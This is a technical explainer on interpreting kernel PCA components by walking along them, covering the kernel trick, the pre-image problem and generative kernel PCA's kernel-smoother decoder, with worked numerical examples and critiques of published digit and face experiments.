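# Interpreting Latent Spaces by Walking Along Kernel PCA Components

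## What is a walk along a kernel principal component?

A walk along a kernel principal component is a way to work out what the component represents. Kernel principal component analysis (kernel PCA) describes each item in a collection, such as an image, by a short list of numbers, one for each component. Nobody chooses what these numbers mean, because a statistical method defines them. To interpret one, an analyst changes it a little at a time, turns each altered list back into an image, and looks at what varies from one image to the next.

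Winant, Schreurs and Suykens (2021), in *Latent Space Exploration Using Generative Kernel PCA*, walked along a kernel principal component of handwritten digits. They took 1,000 zeros and 1,000 ones from MNIST, a standard collection of small grey-scale scans, and used kernel PCA to reduce each scan to ten numbers. Then they varied the first number and kept the other nine fixed. The pictures generated from these numbers change gradually from zeros to ones. Kernel PCA was given no labels, so it separated the zeros from the ones using only the pixels.

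### Representations and linear PCA

A representation is the set of numbers that a method or model uses to describe an input. An MNIST scan has 28 × 28 pixels, so a list of 784 brightness values is one representation of it, and the ten numbers from kernel PCA are another. The latent space is the space in which such representations are points. Here it has ten axes, and an image's latent coordinates are its positions along them.

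Ordinary, or linear, PCA is the simplest way to get coordinates of this kind. Take $N$ inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$, each a vector, with mean $\bar{x}$. Linear PCA looks for the direction $w_1$ along which the inputs vary most, then for the direction $w_2$, at right angles to the first, that has most of the remaining variance, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix

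$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (x_i - \bar{x})(x_i - \bar{x})^\top ,$$

that is, the vectors that $C$ stretches without turning, $C w_j = \mu_j w_j$. The stretching factor $\mu_j$ is the variance along $w_j$. An input's coordinate on component $j$ is $z_j = w_j^\top (x - \bar{x})$, and the way back is just as short: $\hat{x} = \bar{x} + \sum_j z_j w_j$.

When the inputs are images, each $w_j$ is also an image (with some negative pixel values), and a walk along it adds increasing amounts of that image to the starting picture. The walk is a straight line through pixel space, so every pixel changes at a constant rate. Such a walk is easy to compute, but it can't reproduce the tilting of a pen stroke, because a given pixel darkens as the stroke sweeps over it and then lightens again.

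*Kernel PCA*, a page in the documentation of the Python library scikit-learn, illustrates the problem with 1,000 two-dimensional points on two nested circles. The inner circle is 0.3 times the size of the outer, and the points have a little noise. They spread equally in all directions, so no direction stands out and linear PCA only rotates the picture. Projecting the points onto any straight line puts the inner circle in the middle of the outer one. The two groups differ in their distance from the centre, which no linear function of the two coordinates can express.

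A quadratic function can. Send each point $x = (x_1, x_2)$ to the three numbers

$$\phi(x) = \left(x_1^2,\; x_2^2,\; \sqrt{2}\,x_1 x_2\right).$$

On a circle of radius $r$, the first two entries of $\phi$ add up to $r^2$. If the outer radius is 1 and the inner radius is 0.3, the sum is 1 on the outer circle and 0.09 on the inner one, so a flat plane separates the groups. A map like $\phi$ is called a feature map, and the space it maps into is called the feature space. Kernel PCA is linear PCA in that space.

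(The separating direction is not automatically the first component, though. For two noiseless circles with equally many points, the variance along it is about 0.10, while the other two directions each have about 0.13, so it comes third. The order of components is an order of variance, whatever the analyst happens to be interested in.)

### The kernel

Explicit feature maps quickly become unmanageable. *Nonlinear Component Analysis as a Kernel Eigenvalue Problem* (Schölkopf, Smola and Müller, 1998) gives the example of 16 × 16 pixel images, for which a feature space of all products of five pixels has about $10^{10}$ dimensions. The paper's method avoids computing the mapped points, because PCA needs only the inner product of each pair. For the quadratic map above, this inner product is $\phi(x)^\top \phi(y) = (x^\top y)^2$, which takes two multiplications, an addition and a squaring in the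 original space.

A kernel is a function $k(x, y)$ that scores the similarity of two inputs and equals the inner product of their images in some feature space. The analyst usually picks the kernel and never writes down the map. This works for any symmetric function whose matrices of pairwise values have no negative eigenvalues. The digit walk used the most common choice, the Gaussian kernel,

$$k(x, y) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - y\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

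which equals 1 when the two inputs coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how fast it falls. Its feature space has infinitely many dimensions.

Published bandwidths should be compared with care because the kernel formula varies. Winant and colleagues divide the squared distance by $2\sigma^2$, as above. Suykens (2017), in *Deep Restricted Kernel Machines Using Conjugate Feature Duality*, divides it by $\sigma^2$, so the same $\sigma$ gives a narrower kernel. Scikit-learn instead multiplies it by a parameter $\gamma$.

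The nested circles example uses $\gamma = 10$. Two neighbours on the same circle, 0.2 apart, have a similarity of 0.67, while the closest two points on different circles, 0.7 apart, have a similarity of 0.007. Points on different circles therefore have almost no similarity under this kernel, and a straight line can separate the circles in scikit-learn's plot of the first two kernel components.

### From similarities to coordinates

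How can anyone search for directions in a space with infinitely many dimensions? Only a small part of it matters. If a direction is at right angles to all the mapped inputs, the data do not vary along it at all, so every component with some variance must be a weighted sum of mapped inputs:

$$\psi_j = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_{ij}\, \tilde{\phi}(x_i).$$

The tilde marks centring, so $\tilde\phi(x)$ is $\phi(x)$ minus the mean of all the mapped inputs. The unknowns are now the $N$ weights $\alpha_{ij}$, one for each example.

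Centring looks like an obstacle, since nobody can write down the mean of points in an infinite-dimensional space. But the inner products of centred points follow from those of uncentred ones. Collect the similarities in the kernel matrix $K$, with entries $K_{ij} = k(x_i, x_j)$. From each entry subtract the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then add back the mean of the whole matrix. N'konzi and Klus (2026), in *Solving the pre-image problem in kernel PCA*, write this compactly as

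$$\tilde{K} = C_N K C_N, \qquad C_N = I - \tfrac{1}{N}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top ,$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of $N$ ones.

Put the weighted sum into the eigenvector equation of PCA in the feature space, take the inner product of both sides with each mapped input, and the feature map drops out. What remains is the eigenvalue problem of kernel PCA:

$$\tilde{K}\alpha_j = \lambda_j \alpha_j .$$

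The variance along component $j$ is $\lambda_j / N$. Scaling the weights so that $\lambda_j \lVert\alpha_j\rVert^2 = 1$ gives $\psi_j$ a length of one. The number of components can nearly equal the number of examples, even when the examples far outnumber the pixels. In practice, analysts keep only the leading components.

The coordinates of any input $x$, old or new, need nothing beyond its similarities to the $N$ examples. Put these in a column $k_x$ and centre it in the same way:

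$$z_j(x) = \alpha_j^\top \tilde{k}_x, \qquad \tilde{k}_x = C_N\left(k_x - \tfrac{1}{N}K\mathbf{1}\right).$$

For an example that was already in the collection this shortens to $z_j(x_i) = \lambda_j \alpha_{ij}$.

A collection of three images is small enough to follow by hand. Suppose two of them are zeros with a similarity of 0.8, and the third is a one whose similarity to either zero is 0.1. Then

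$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 & 0.1\\ 0.8 & 1 & 0.1\\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \tilde{K} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.29 & 0.09 & -0.38\\ 0.09 & 0.29 & -0.38\\ -0.38 & -0.38 & 0.76\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues of $\tilde K$ are about 1.13, 0.20 and 0. On the first component, both zeros have the coordinate 0.43 and the one has −0.87, so this component separates the two digits. On the second, the zeros have the coordinates 0.32 and −0.32 and the one has 0, so this component captures the difference between the two zeros. A fourth image with a similarity of 0.5 to each of the three has a first coordinate of −0.18, between the zeros and the one, and a second coordinate of 0. The calculation uses the pixels only through the similarities.

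The sign of such coordinates is arbitrary, because if $\alpha_j$ solves the eigenvalue problem then so does $-\alpha_j$, so it doesn't matter that the zeros are on the positive side. The scale differs between papers. Suykens and colleagues use the entries of eigenvectors of length one as coordinates in restricted kernel machines, a formulation of kernel methods with "visible units" (the mapped inputs) and "hidden units" (their latent coordinates). An eigenvector of length one with 2,000 entries has entries of about 0.02 in size, which is why the digits in the plots of Winant and colleagues lie between roughly −0.06 and 0.08 on the first axis. A step of a given size in these units is $\sqrt{\lambda_j}$ times as long in the feature space, so the same step is longer there on a leading component than on a later one.

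### The walk

With coordinates in hand, the walk itself is simple. Choose a starting point $z^{(0)}$, usually the latent coordinates of a real example. Choose a component $j$. Change the $j$-th coordinate in small steps and hold the rest fixed,

$$z^{(t)} = z^{(0)} + t\,\delta\, e_j, \qquad t = 0, 1, 2, \dots,$$

where $\delta$ is the step size and $e_j$ is a list with a 1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. Turn each position back into an image or a signal by means of a decoder, which is any rule that leads from latent coordinates to an input. Then look for what changes. Much of the literature has the word "traversal" for the same thing, as do Winant, Achten and Suykens (2025), in *Generative Kernel Spectral Clustering*, who move along the directions of clusters in a trained model.

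The path is a straight line in the feature space, but unlike the linear walk, it can bend in pixel space. With kernel PCA, the formula $\hat{x} = \bar{x} + \sum_j z_j w_j$ no longer applies. For most positions on the line, there is no input that the feature map sends exactly there (no exact pre-image), so the decoder has to approximate one.

Winant and colleagues built a Matlab tool for the procedure. The user picks a starting example and a kernel, and sets a value for each component. One panel shows a scatter plot of the data along two components with the current position marked, and another shows the decoded image. From the scatter plot, the user can see whether the walk is still among real examples or has strayed into an empty region.

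A walk can easily stray from the data, partly because it changes one coordinate at a time. The latent coordinates that kernel PCA produces are uncorrelated across the examples, but they can still depend on each other. For example, points spread evenly around a circle have uncorrelated horizontal and vertical coordinates, yet each coordinate determines the other up to its sign, so changing one while holding the other fixed immediately moves a point off the circle. An analyst would like a disentangled representation, in which each coordinate changes one factor of the data, such as a digit's slant, and leaves the others alone. Solving the eigenvalue problem does not guarantee this, and whether a component behaves this way depends on the particular data and kernel.

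The method developed over more than twenty years. Schölkopf, Smola and Müller (1997) introduced kernel PCA in *Kernel principal component analysis*, presented at a conference in Lausanne. It followed a technical report of December 1996, and the full journal article appeared in 1998. They already noted that linear PCA's main remaining advantage was that it could reconstruct patterns from their components. Suykens published restricted kernel machines in 2017. A year later, Schreurs and Suykens (2018) used that formulation in *Generative Kernel PCA* to turn hidden units, including new ones, into data. Winant and colleagues presented the exploration tool in Brussels in November 2019. An early version of their paper covers digits and faces, and the preprint of May 2021 adds heartbeats.

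### Describing data and describing a network

Kernel PCA accepts any list of numbers as input, and what we can learn from a walk depends on where those numbers come from. The studies of digits, faces and heartbeats use the recordings themselves, namely the pixels of 2,000 scans, the pixels of 1,720 photographs, and 785 heartbeats from electrocardiograms (ECGs), each a filtered stretch of 180 voltage readings. The only other ingredient is the kernel, a similarity score that the analyst chooses. A component in these studies is therefore a direction in which the recordings differ according to that score, and it can't explain a trained model's inner workings because no trained model is involved.

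The list can also hold the activations of one layer of a neural network, which are the numbers that the layer's units produce when the network processes an image. Kernel PCA on the activations of many images describes how the network arranges those images at that layer. This arrangement depends on what the network learned, so training the network differently changes the components even when the images are the same.

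Montavon and colleagues used kernel PCA in this second way in 2011. *Learning Feature Hierarchies with Centered Deep Boltzmann Machines* (2012) explains that they built a separate kernel for each layer, computed its leading components, and measured how much information about the images' correct labels those few components contained. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) reports that a linear classifier needed fewer components to do well at deeper layers. They used convolutional networks of limited depth, with 10,000 training images from MNIST and from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. This is evidence that training had concentrated the relevant differences in a few directions. The study involved no walk or decoder, so it doesn't show what any single component would look like as a picture.

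The two uses are easy to confuse because "latent space" is the usual term in both and the pictures can look much alike. The walks on digits, faces and heartbeats don't depend on what a network learns from the same data. For example, training a face-recognition network on the same 1,720 photographs until it ignored the lighting would not change the walks through those photographs.

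## How is a position in feature space turned back into an image or a signal?

The latent coordinates at each step of a walk determine one point $p$ in the feature space. Finding an input $x$ such that $\phi(x) = p$ is called the pre-image problem.

Honeine and Richard (2011), in *Preimage Problem in Kernel-Based Machine Learning*, classify the problem as ill-posed, meaning that a solution may not exist, may not be unique, or may change abruptly when $p$ changes slightly. With a Gaussian kernel, the difficulty is that an exact solution may not exist. If one does exist, it is unique, because the squared distance between the images of two inputs in feature space is $2 - 2k(x, y)$, which is zero only when the inputs are the same.

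### Why almost no position has an exact pre-image

The Gaussian kernel gives every input $x$ a similarity to itself of $k(x, x) = 1$. Since $k(x, x)$ is the inner product of $\phi(x)$ with itself, $\phi(x)$ always has length 1, so all inputs map onto the unit sphere around the origin of the feature space.

A walk is a straight line. Kernel PCA measures coordinates from the mean of the mapped examples, $\bar\phi$, so the line's position relative to the sphere only becomes clear once the mean is back in the formula. A walk along component $k$ that starts at latent coordinates $z_1, \dots, z_q$ visits the points

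$$p(t) = p(0) + t\,\delta\,\psi_k, \qquad p(0) = \bar\phi + \sum_{j=1}^{q} z_j \psi_j ,$$

and their squared length is

$$\lVert p(t)\rVert^2 = \lVert p(0)\rVert^2 + 2t\delta\,\langle p(0), \psi_k\rangle + t^2\delta^2 .$$

Setting this equal to 1 gives a quadratic equation in $t$, which has at most two solutions, so at most two positions on the walk can have an exact pre-image. This holds for any data, bandwidth and component, and for any other kernel with constant $k(x,x)$.

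Even a point on the sphere may have no pre-image. $\phi(x)$ can be thought of as the function $k(x, \cdot)$, a bell-shaped bump centred on $x$. A position on a walk is a weighted sum of mapped examples, so it is a sum of many bumps, some with negative weights. Mika, Schölkopf and colleagues pointed out in *Kernel PCA and De-Noising in Feature Spaces* that only single bumps have pre-images, and that a sum of Gaussian bumps with different centres is never a single Gaussian bump.

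The starting point usually has the same defect because keeping only the leading components (ten in the digit walk) shifts it away from the original scan's exact position in feature space before the walk begins.

Kwok and Tsang (2004), in *The Pre-Image Problem in Kernel Methods*, conclude that one has to settle for an approximation. An obvious candidate is the input that maps closest to $p$ in feature space, and several decoders search for it or estimate it by other means. Generative kernel PCA, which produced the walks on digits, faces and heartbeats, averages training examples instead of searching.

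### Generative kernel PCA

Schreurs and Suykens base their method on the restricted Boltzmann machine, a neural network with visible units for the data and hidden units for features of the data. An energy function assigns a number to each joint state of the units. Its central term is $-v^\top W h$, where $v$ holds the visible units, $h$ the hidden units and $W$ the connection strengths between them. The units of a Boltzmann machine are usually binary and random, and training relies on repeated sampling. A restricted kernel machine keeps the term $-v^\top W h$ but has continuous units and no probabilities, so it can be trained by solving an eigenvalue problem instead of sampling.

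Suykens obtains the energy from kernel PCA itself. Let $v_i = \tilde\phi(x_i)$ be the centred image of example $i$, and let $W$ have one column for each component. The vector $e_i = W^\top v_i$ holds the example's projections onto those columns. Kernel PCA looks for projections with large variance while keeping $W$ from growing, so the quantity to minimise contains $-\tfrac12 e_i^\top \Lambda^{-1} e_i$ for each example, where $\Lambda$ is a diagonal matrix of positive numbers. The hidden units come in through an inequality that holds for any $e$ and $h$:

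$$\tfrac12\, e^\top \Lambda^{-1} e + \tfrac12\, h^\top \Lambda h \;\ge\; e^\top h .$$

(The left side minus the right side is half the squared length of $\Lambda^{-1/2}e - \Lambda^{1/2}h$, which can't be negative.) The inequality yields an upper bound on the original objective. With one number in $\Lambda$ for each component, as Pandey, Schreurs and Suykens (2019), in *Generative Restricted Kernel Machines*, write it, the bound is

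$$J_{\text{train}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i^\top W h_i + \frac12 \sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i^\top \Lambda h_i + \frac{\eta}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(W^\top W),$$

where $\eta$ controls the penalty on large connections. For training, one "clamps" the visible units: Tonin, Patrinos and Suykens (2020), in *Unsupervised learning of disentangled representations in deep restricted kernel machines*, explain this as fixing them at the training data while solving for the rest. Setting the derivatives with respect to $h_i$ and $W$ to zero gives

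$$\Lambda h_i = W^\top v_i, \qquad W = \frac1\eta \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i h_i^\top .$$

Now put the formula for $W$ into the equation for $h_i$. The images $v_i$ then occur only in inner products, and these are the entries of the centred kernel matrix. With $\eta = 1$ and the hidden units of all examples as the columns of a matrix $H$, the result is

$$\tilde K H^\top = H^\top \Lambda ,$$

the eigenvalue problem of kernel PCA. The numbers in $\Lambda$ are its eigenvalues and the hidden units are the entries of its eigenvectors.

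Suykens notes that the energy equals zero for every choice of eigenvectors, so keeping those with the largest eigenvalues is a separate decision.

To generate something new, Schreurs and Suykens reverse the roles. They fix the hidden units at the chosen position $h^\star$, keep the trained $W$, and solve for the visible units. The generating objective adds a term that keeps the visible units from growing without limit:

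$$J_{\text{gen}}(v^\star) = -v^{\star\top} W h^\star + \tfrac12\, v^{\star\top} v^\star .$$

Its derivative is zero when

$$v^\star = W h^\star = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde\phi(x_i)\, h_i^\top h^\star = \sum_{j=1}^{q} \sqrt{\lambda_j}\, h^\star_j\, \psi_j .$$

This is the generating equation. Its last form shows that $v^\star$ is the point with the given coordinates along the components, so the energy leads to the same straight line as before. With a linear kernel, the equation reduces to the reconstruction formula of linear PCA. The papers write the solution as $\phi(x^\star)$, as if it were the image of some input $x^\star$, but the minimisation ranges over the entire feature space, so the solution need not lie on the sphere. Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that $x^\star$ may not exist.

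### From similarities to a picture

With a Gaussian kernel nobody can write $v^\star$ down, but its inner products with the training examples are easy to compute. Multiplying the generating equation by $\tilde\phi(x_i)^\top$, once for each example, gives $N$ numbers:

$$\hat k_i = \tilde\phi(x_i)^\top v^\star, \qquad \hat k = \tilde K H^\top h^\star = H^\top \Lambda h^\star .$$

Schreurs and Suykens treat these as the similarities between the new point and the examples. Each component contributes its eigenvector multiplied by its eigenvalue and the chosen coordinate.

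If $v^\star$ is the centred image of an actual input, the $\hat k_i$ are that input's centred kernel values. At any other position, they are inner products that may take values no input could produce. For example, the similarity between two inputs can't exceed 1, but $\hat k_i$ grows without limit as a walk continues.

The next step is to use the similarities as weights in an average, and this requires some rescaling. The rows of $\tilde K$ sum to zero, and so do its columns, so the $N$ similarities add up to zero at every position. Some of them must be negative unless all are zero, and a weighted average over all the examples would divide by zero. Schreurs and Suykens scale the similarities to lie between 0 and 1, and so do Pandey and colleagues and Winant and colleagues, but none of the three papers gives a formula. A plausible choice is min-max scaling,

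$$\tilde k_i = \frac{\hat k_i - \min_l \hat k_l}{\max_l \hat k_l - \min_l \hat k_l},$$

which gives the most similar example a weight of 1 and the least similar a weight of 0.

The decoder is then a kernel smoother, an average of the $S$ most similar training examples:

$$\hat x = \frac{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{S}} \tilde k_i\, x_i}{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{S}} \tilde k_i},$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of those $S$ examples. For images, this means multiplying each selected image by its weight, adding them pixel by pixel, and dividing by the total weight. For heartbeats, the same sum runs over voltage readings.

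### A walk through three numbers

A data set of three numbers is small enough to show what this decoder does. Let the inputs be −1, 0 and 1, and let the kernel equal 1/2 at distance 1. A Gaussian kernel must then equal $(1/2)^4 = 1/16$ at distance 2. The kernel matrix and its centred version are

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 & 0.0625\\ 0.5 & 1 & 0.5\\ 0.0625 & 0.5 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \tilde K \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.528 & -0.118 & -0.410\\ -0.118 & 0.236 & -0.118\\ -0.410 & -0.118 & 0.528\end{pmatrix}.$$

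The eigenvalues of $\tilde K$ are 0.9375, with eigenvector $(-1, 0, 1)/\sqrt2$, and 0.3542, with eigenvector $(1, -2, 1)/\sqrt6$. The first component orders the inputs from −1 to 1, and the second separates the middle input from the outer two. Using the eigenvector entries as coordinates, the input 1 is at (0.707, 0.408), the input 0 is at (0, −0.816), and the input −1 is at (−0.707, 0.408).

Start at the mean of the mapped inputs, where both coordinates are zero, and walk along the first component. At coordinate $h_1$ the similarities to −1, 0 and 1 are $0.663\,h_1 \times (-1, 0, 1)$. For any positive $h_1$, min-max scaling turns them into 0, 0.5 and 1. With $S = 3$, the decoded value is

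$$\hat x = \frac{0 \times (-1) + 0.5 \times 0 + 1 \times 1}{0 + 0.5 + 1} = 0.667 .$$

The step size cancels out, so every positive position on the walk decodes to 0.667 and every negative one to −0.667. At the mean, all the similarities are zero and the formula is undefined.

With any data set, this scaling makes each side of a walk that starts from the mean produce a single picture, because all similarities grow in proportion along the walk and the scaling removes the common factor.

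The sphere argument also applies to this line. The mean has length 0.755, and the line crosses the unit sphere at a distance of 0.656 on either side of the mean. On the positive side, the crossing point is $0.81\,\phi(1) + 0.33\,\phi(0) - 0.15\,\phi(-1)$, a mixture of three bumps. So no position on this walk has an exact pre-image.

Decoding can be inexact even when the position is the image of an actual input. With both of its coordinates, the input 1 has the similarities −0.410, −0.118 and 0.528. They scale to 0, 0.311 and 1, so the decoded value is $1/1.311 = 0.763$. The exact pre-image is 1, and the smoother misses it by almost a quarter because the input 0 still has some weight, which brings the average closer to 0.

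These numbers depend on the scaling. Setting negative similarities to zero and dividing by the largest similarity also gives weights between 0 and 1, but both calculations would then give exactly 1.

Starting from an example produces a different sequence. The table shows the decoded values for three walks along the first component, as the first coordinate falls from 0.707 to 0. The walks differ only in the second coordinate, which stays fixed at its starting value in each walk.

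| First coordinate | Second coordinate of the mean | Second coordinate of the input 0 | Second coordinate of the input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.707 | 0.667 | 0.533 | 0.763 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.492 | 0.811 |
| 0.3 | 0.667 | 0.418 | 0.948 |
| 0.2 | 0.667 | 0.353 | 0.749 |
| 0.1 | 0.667 | 0.240 | 0.374 |
| 0 | undefined | 0 | 0 |

The walk that starts at the input 1 runs straight towards the image of −1, so it has the maximum of two exact pre-images, 1 at the start and −1 at the other end. The decoded value starts at 0.763, although the exact pre-image there is 1. It rises to 1 when the coordinate has fallen to about 0.27, and then drops. An analyst who saw only the outputs would report that the component first increases the value and then decreases it, but the increase comes entirely from the decoder.

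Halfway along, the position lies midway between the images of −1 and 1, and the smoother returns their average, 0. The example 0 is the least similar of the three and has a weight of zero, so it contributes nothing to this result.

### What averaging does to the pictures

The weights are never negative, and dividing them by their total makes them add up to 1. Every decoded pixel therefore stays between the darkest and brightest values it has among the selected examples, however far the walk goes. A walk with linear PCA has no such limit and eventually produces pixel values that no photograph could contain.

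This makes the smoother's pictures look plausible even when the position is implausible. Far along a walk, the chosen component dominates the similarities, and the output settles on a weighted average of the $S$ examples with the largest coordinates on that component. All three walks in the table approach 0.667. When a picture stops changing, the walk may have gone past the last examples. A scatter plot of the coordinates would reveal this, but the picture would not.

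Averages also hide differences between the examples. If the selected examples are two scans of the digit 1, one leaning left and the other right, their average is a pair of faint crossed strokes. An upright 1 appears only if the set contains 1s that are nearly upright. When the data include many intermediate slants, the selected examples change along the way, so the smoother can imitate a gradual rotation. Where the data have a gap, it fades one group of examples into another.

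In an early experiment with straight lines in feature space, Kwok and Tsang used a kernel method to group 3,000 scans of handwritten digits into ten clusters. They drew lines between the cluster centres in feature space and decoded evenly spaced points on each line with their own method. They judged the results visually better than the baseline, cross-fading, which mixes two images pixel by pixel in changing proportions. They also warned that decoded points may fall outside the distribution of the data. The kernel smoother also cross-fades, mixing up to $S$ images in proportions that the kernel determines.

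The output can also jump. As the position moves, an example outside the selected set may become more similar than the least similar example inside it. The two have equal weight at that moment, and the smoother replaces one image with the other. In the extreme case $S = 1$, the decoder returns the most similar example unchanged. In the three-number data set, the walk from the input 0 then outputs 0 until the first coordinate reaches 0.53, and 1 from there on.

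Larger sets make the jumps smaller. The example that drops out has the smallest of the $S$ weights, so its share of the average is at most $1/S$, and the picture changes by at most $1/S$ of the difference between that example and its replacement. With the 15 neighbours of the digit walk, that is under 7 per cent of the brightness range in any pixel, which is hard to notice. Selecting the $S$ examples first and applying min-max scaling only to them removes the jump, because the least similar example then has a weight of zero (unless all of them tie). The papers don't specify this order either.

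### The user's choices

Five choices shape a walk once the data and the type of kernel are fixed.

The bandwidth is the first setting to choose because it determines both the similarities and the components. If it is far too small, each example is similar only to itself, the kernel matrix is nearly the identity, and the components have almost equal variance. If it is very large, the centred similarities become nearly proportional to ordinary inner products of the centred inputs, and kernel PCA turns into linear PCA. Even then, the smoother averages examples, so the decoded walk differs from a linear one.

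How much of the starting example is preserved depends on the number of components used. With only the first component, the input 1 in the three-number data set decodes to 0.667, the same as any other position on the positive side. Adding the second component raises this to 0.763. The components held fixed during a walk carry whatever distinguishes the starting example from others with the same coordinate on the chosen component.

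A small $S$ gives crisp pictures close to individual examples, with visible jumps between them, while a large $S$ gives gradual changes but blurs the pictures. It makes sense to judge $S$ relative to the size and variety of the data. The digit walk averages 15 of 2,000 scans, the face walks 45 of 1,720 photographs, and the heartbeat walks 10 of 785 beats, so each picture draws on less than 3 per cent of the collection.

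The starting point fixes the coordinates along all the other components, and the table shows how strongly it can affect the sequence. An interpretation based on a single starting point may describe that example more than the component. Repeating the walk from several examples would be an easy way to check this.

The step size determines how many pictures there are and how far apart they are along the component. Steps that are too large can skip a change or immediately move outside the range of the data, while very small steps produce long runs of nearly identical pictures. The range of the real examples' coordinates on the chosen component is a better guide to step size than a fixed number.

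### The demonstrations of 2018

Schreurs and Suykens first used the method to remove noise. They took 500 points from a circle of radius 1 with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.3, kept two components of a Gaussian kernel with $\sigma^2 = 1$, and decoded each point as an average of its $S = 150$ most similar neighbours. They also tested it on a circle and two lines, with less noise, a narrower kernel ($\sigma^2 = 0.2$), eight components and $S = 100$.

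The smoother's averaging removes most of the noise from the single circle but also shrinks it. Averaging 150 independent errors of size 0.3 with equal weights leaves an error of about 0.02. But 150 of 500 points cover 30 per cent of the circle, and if they are neighbours they form an arc of 108 degrees, whose average lies 0.86 from the centre. Giving the closest points more weight reduces the shrinkage but does not eliminate it.

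They then generated new MNIST digits, each from a single position rather than a walk. They fitted a normal distribution to the hidden units of the training examples and drew a new hidden unit from it for each digit. The two runs used the following settings.

| | Run with two digits | Run with all digits |
|---|---|---|
| Training scans | 50 zeros and 50 ones | 50 of each of the ten digits |
| Bandwidth $\sigma^2$ | 50 | 0.01 |
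| Components | 20 | 50 |
| $S$ | 10 | 100 |
| Result | a zero | a blend, most like a 0 and an 8 |

In the run with two digits, the ten most similar scans were all zeros, so the average was a recognisable zero. In the run with all digits, the average similarity was highest for zeros and eights, and the picture looked most like those two. Schreurs and Suykens attribute the mixing to the larger $S$, which brings images of all the digits into the average.

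Part of the explanation is that the collection had only 50 scans of each digit, so at most half of a set of 100 could show the same digit. Some blending was therefore unavoidable at any position. With an $S$ of 10, all the scans can show the same digit, though this isn't guaranteed.

The comparison still can't isolate the effect of $S$, because the data, the bandwidth and the number of components also changed. The change in bandwidth is the most worrying. If the pixels had the same scale in both runs, reducing $\sigma^2$ from 50 to 0.01 raises every kernel value to the power of 5,000. Two scans with a similarity of 0.99 in the run with two digits would have a similarity of about $10^{-22}$ in the run with all digits. At that bandwidth hardly any scan resembles another, and the "most similar" examples may not look alike, so even a small $S$ might have given a blend. A run with all ten digits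 in which only $S$ changes would be needed to separate the two explanations.

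## What did the walks show on handwritten digits and faces?

Winant and colleagues' evidence for the walks on 2,000 zeros and ones from MNIST is 21 generated pictures and two scatter plots. They used a Gaussian kernel with $\sigma^2 = 50$, ten components and $S = 15$. The pictures form three rows, one for each of the first three components, and dotted lines on the scatter plots mark the walks' routes.

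### Three components of zeros and ones

In the first row, a zero gradually turns into a one along component 1. In the scatter plot, which labels each of the 2,000 scans by digit, zeros and ones occupy different regions along this component. Both the pictures and the labels therefore support interpreting component 1 as a direction from zero to one.

Winant and colleagues are more cautious about the other two rows. They write that component 2 "seems to correlate with the orientation of the digit" and that component 3 "seems to be related to squeezing the zeros together". In the pictures, a digit tilts along one route and a zero changes width along the other. The components may represent slant and width in general, but confirming this would require seeing the same changes from other starting positions, and each component has only one row of pictures.

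The second piece of evidence is the spread of each class. The zeros vary less than the ones on component 2 because, according to Winant and colleagues, turning a zero changes its image less than turning a one. The zeros vary more on component 3, which fits the squeezing, since a one is already a narrow stroke.

A rough calculation supports the point about turning. If a straight stroke 20 pixels long and 2 pixels wide is turned by 30 degrees about its middle, it shares only 8 of its 40 pixels with the original, so 64 pixels differ between the two images. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, the squared distance is 64 and the similarity at $\sigma^2 = 50$ is $e^{-0.64} \approx 0.53$. A perfectly round ring turned about its centre covers the same pixels as before, so the similarity stays at 1. Real zeros are not perfectly round, so turning them changes the image, but less than turning a straight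 stroke does.

This argument uses the coordinates of real scans, so it does not depend on the decoder, but it is still fairly weak evidence. The squared coordinates on each component add up to 1 across the collection, so a larger share for the ones leaves a smaller share for the zeros. Some difference in spread is almost certain on any component, and a wrong reading would match its direction about half the time by chance. Winant and colleagues could also see the plots when they proposed the readings. Anything that varies mainly among the ones, such as stroke length, would produce the same pattern on component 2 as slant.

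The kernel could also produce unequal spreads by itself. Pandey and colleagues applied kernel PCA with a Gaussian kernel ($\sigma = 0.5$) to points in three separate clusters. Walks along the first two components went from cluster to cluster, while walks along components 3, 4 and 5 each moved only within a single cluster. This happened because points in different clusters have almost no similarity, so the kernel matrix is nearly block diagonal, with one block per cluster. Two components are enough to distinguish the three blocks, and each later component lies almost entirely within one of them.

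With two digits, one component is enough to separate the groups, and the digit walks follow the same order. Component 1 moves between the classes, and the next two describe changes within them. If zeros and ones had as little in common as Pandey and colleagues' clusters, every later component would describe variation within only one digit, whatever that variation was. The zeros do have some spread on component 2, so this can only be part of the explanation, but it makes the unequal spreads poor evidence for slant and width in particular.

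### Faces under a moving lamp

For faces, the photographers controlled and recorded the main cause of variation. According to UCSD, the Extended Yale Face Database B contains 16,128 images of 28 people in 9 poses under 64 lighting conditions. Winant and colleagues sampled 1,720 of them and used a Gaussian kernel with $\sigma^2 = 650$, 20 components and $S = 45$.

The researchers marked four regions, A to D, on a scatter plot of the first two components and generated a face from each. The four faces seemed to differ in lighting. They then made two walks between regions, with eight pictures in all. The face becomes brighter between A and B, so they interpret component 1 as the overall level of illumination. The light comes from the right of the face in region C and from the left in region D, so they interpret component 2 as the position of the light source.

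The database records the lamp's azimuth, its horizontal angle from the camera's direction, so Winant and colleagues could check the second reading. They coloured each photograph's point by the sign of this angle. Photographs with the lamp on the subject's left are in the top half of the plot, and those with the lamp on the right are in the bottom half. This is the face study's only check against labels, and it is much better evidence than the pictures because it covers the photographs themselves and doesn't involve the smoother. However, it only tests left against right, not whether the coordinate increases steadily with the angle. Their earlier conference version gave both readings without this check.

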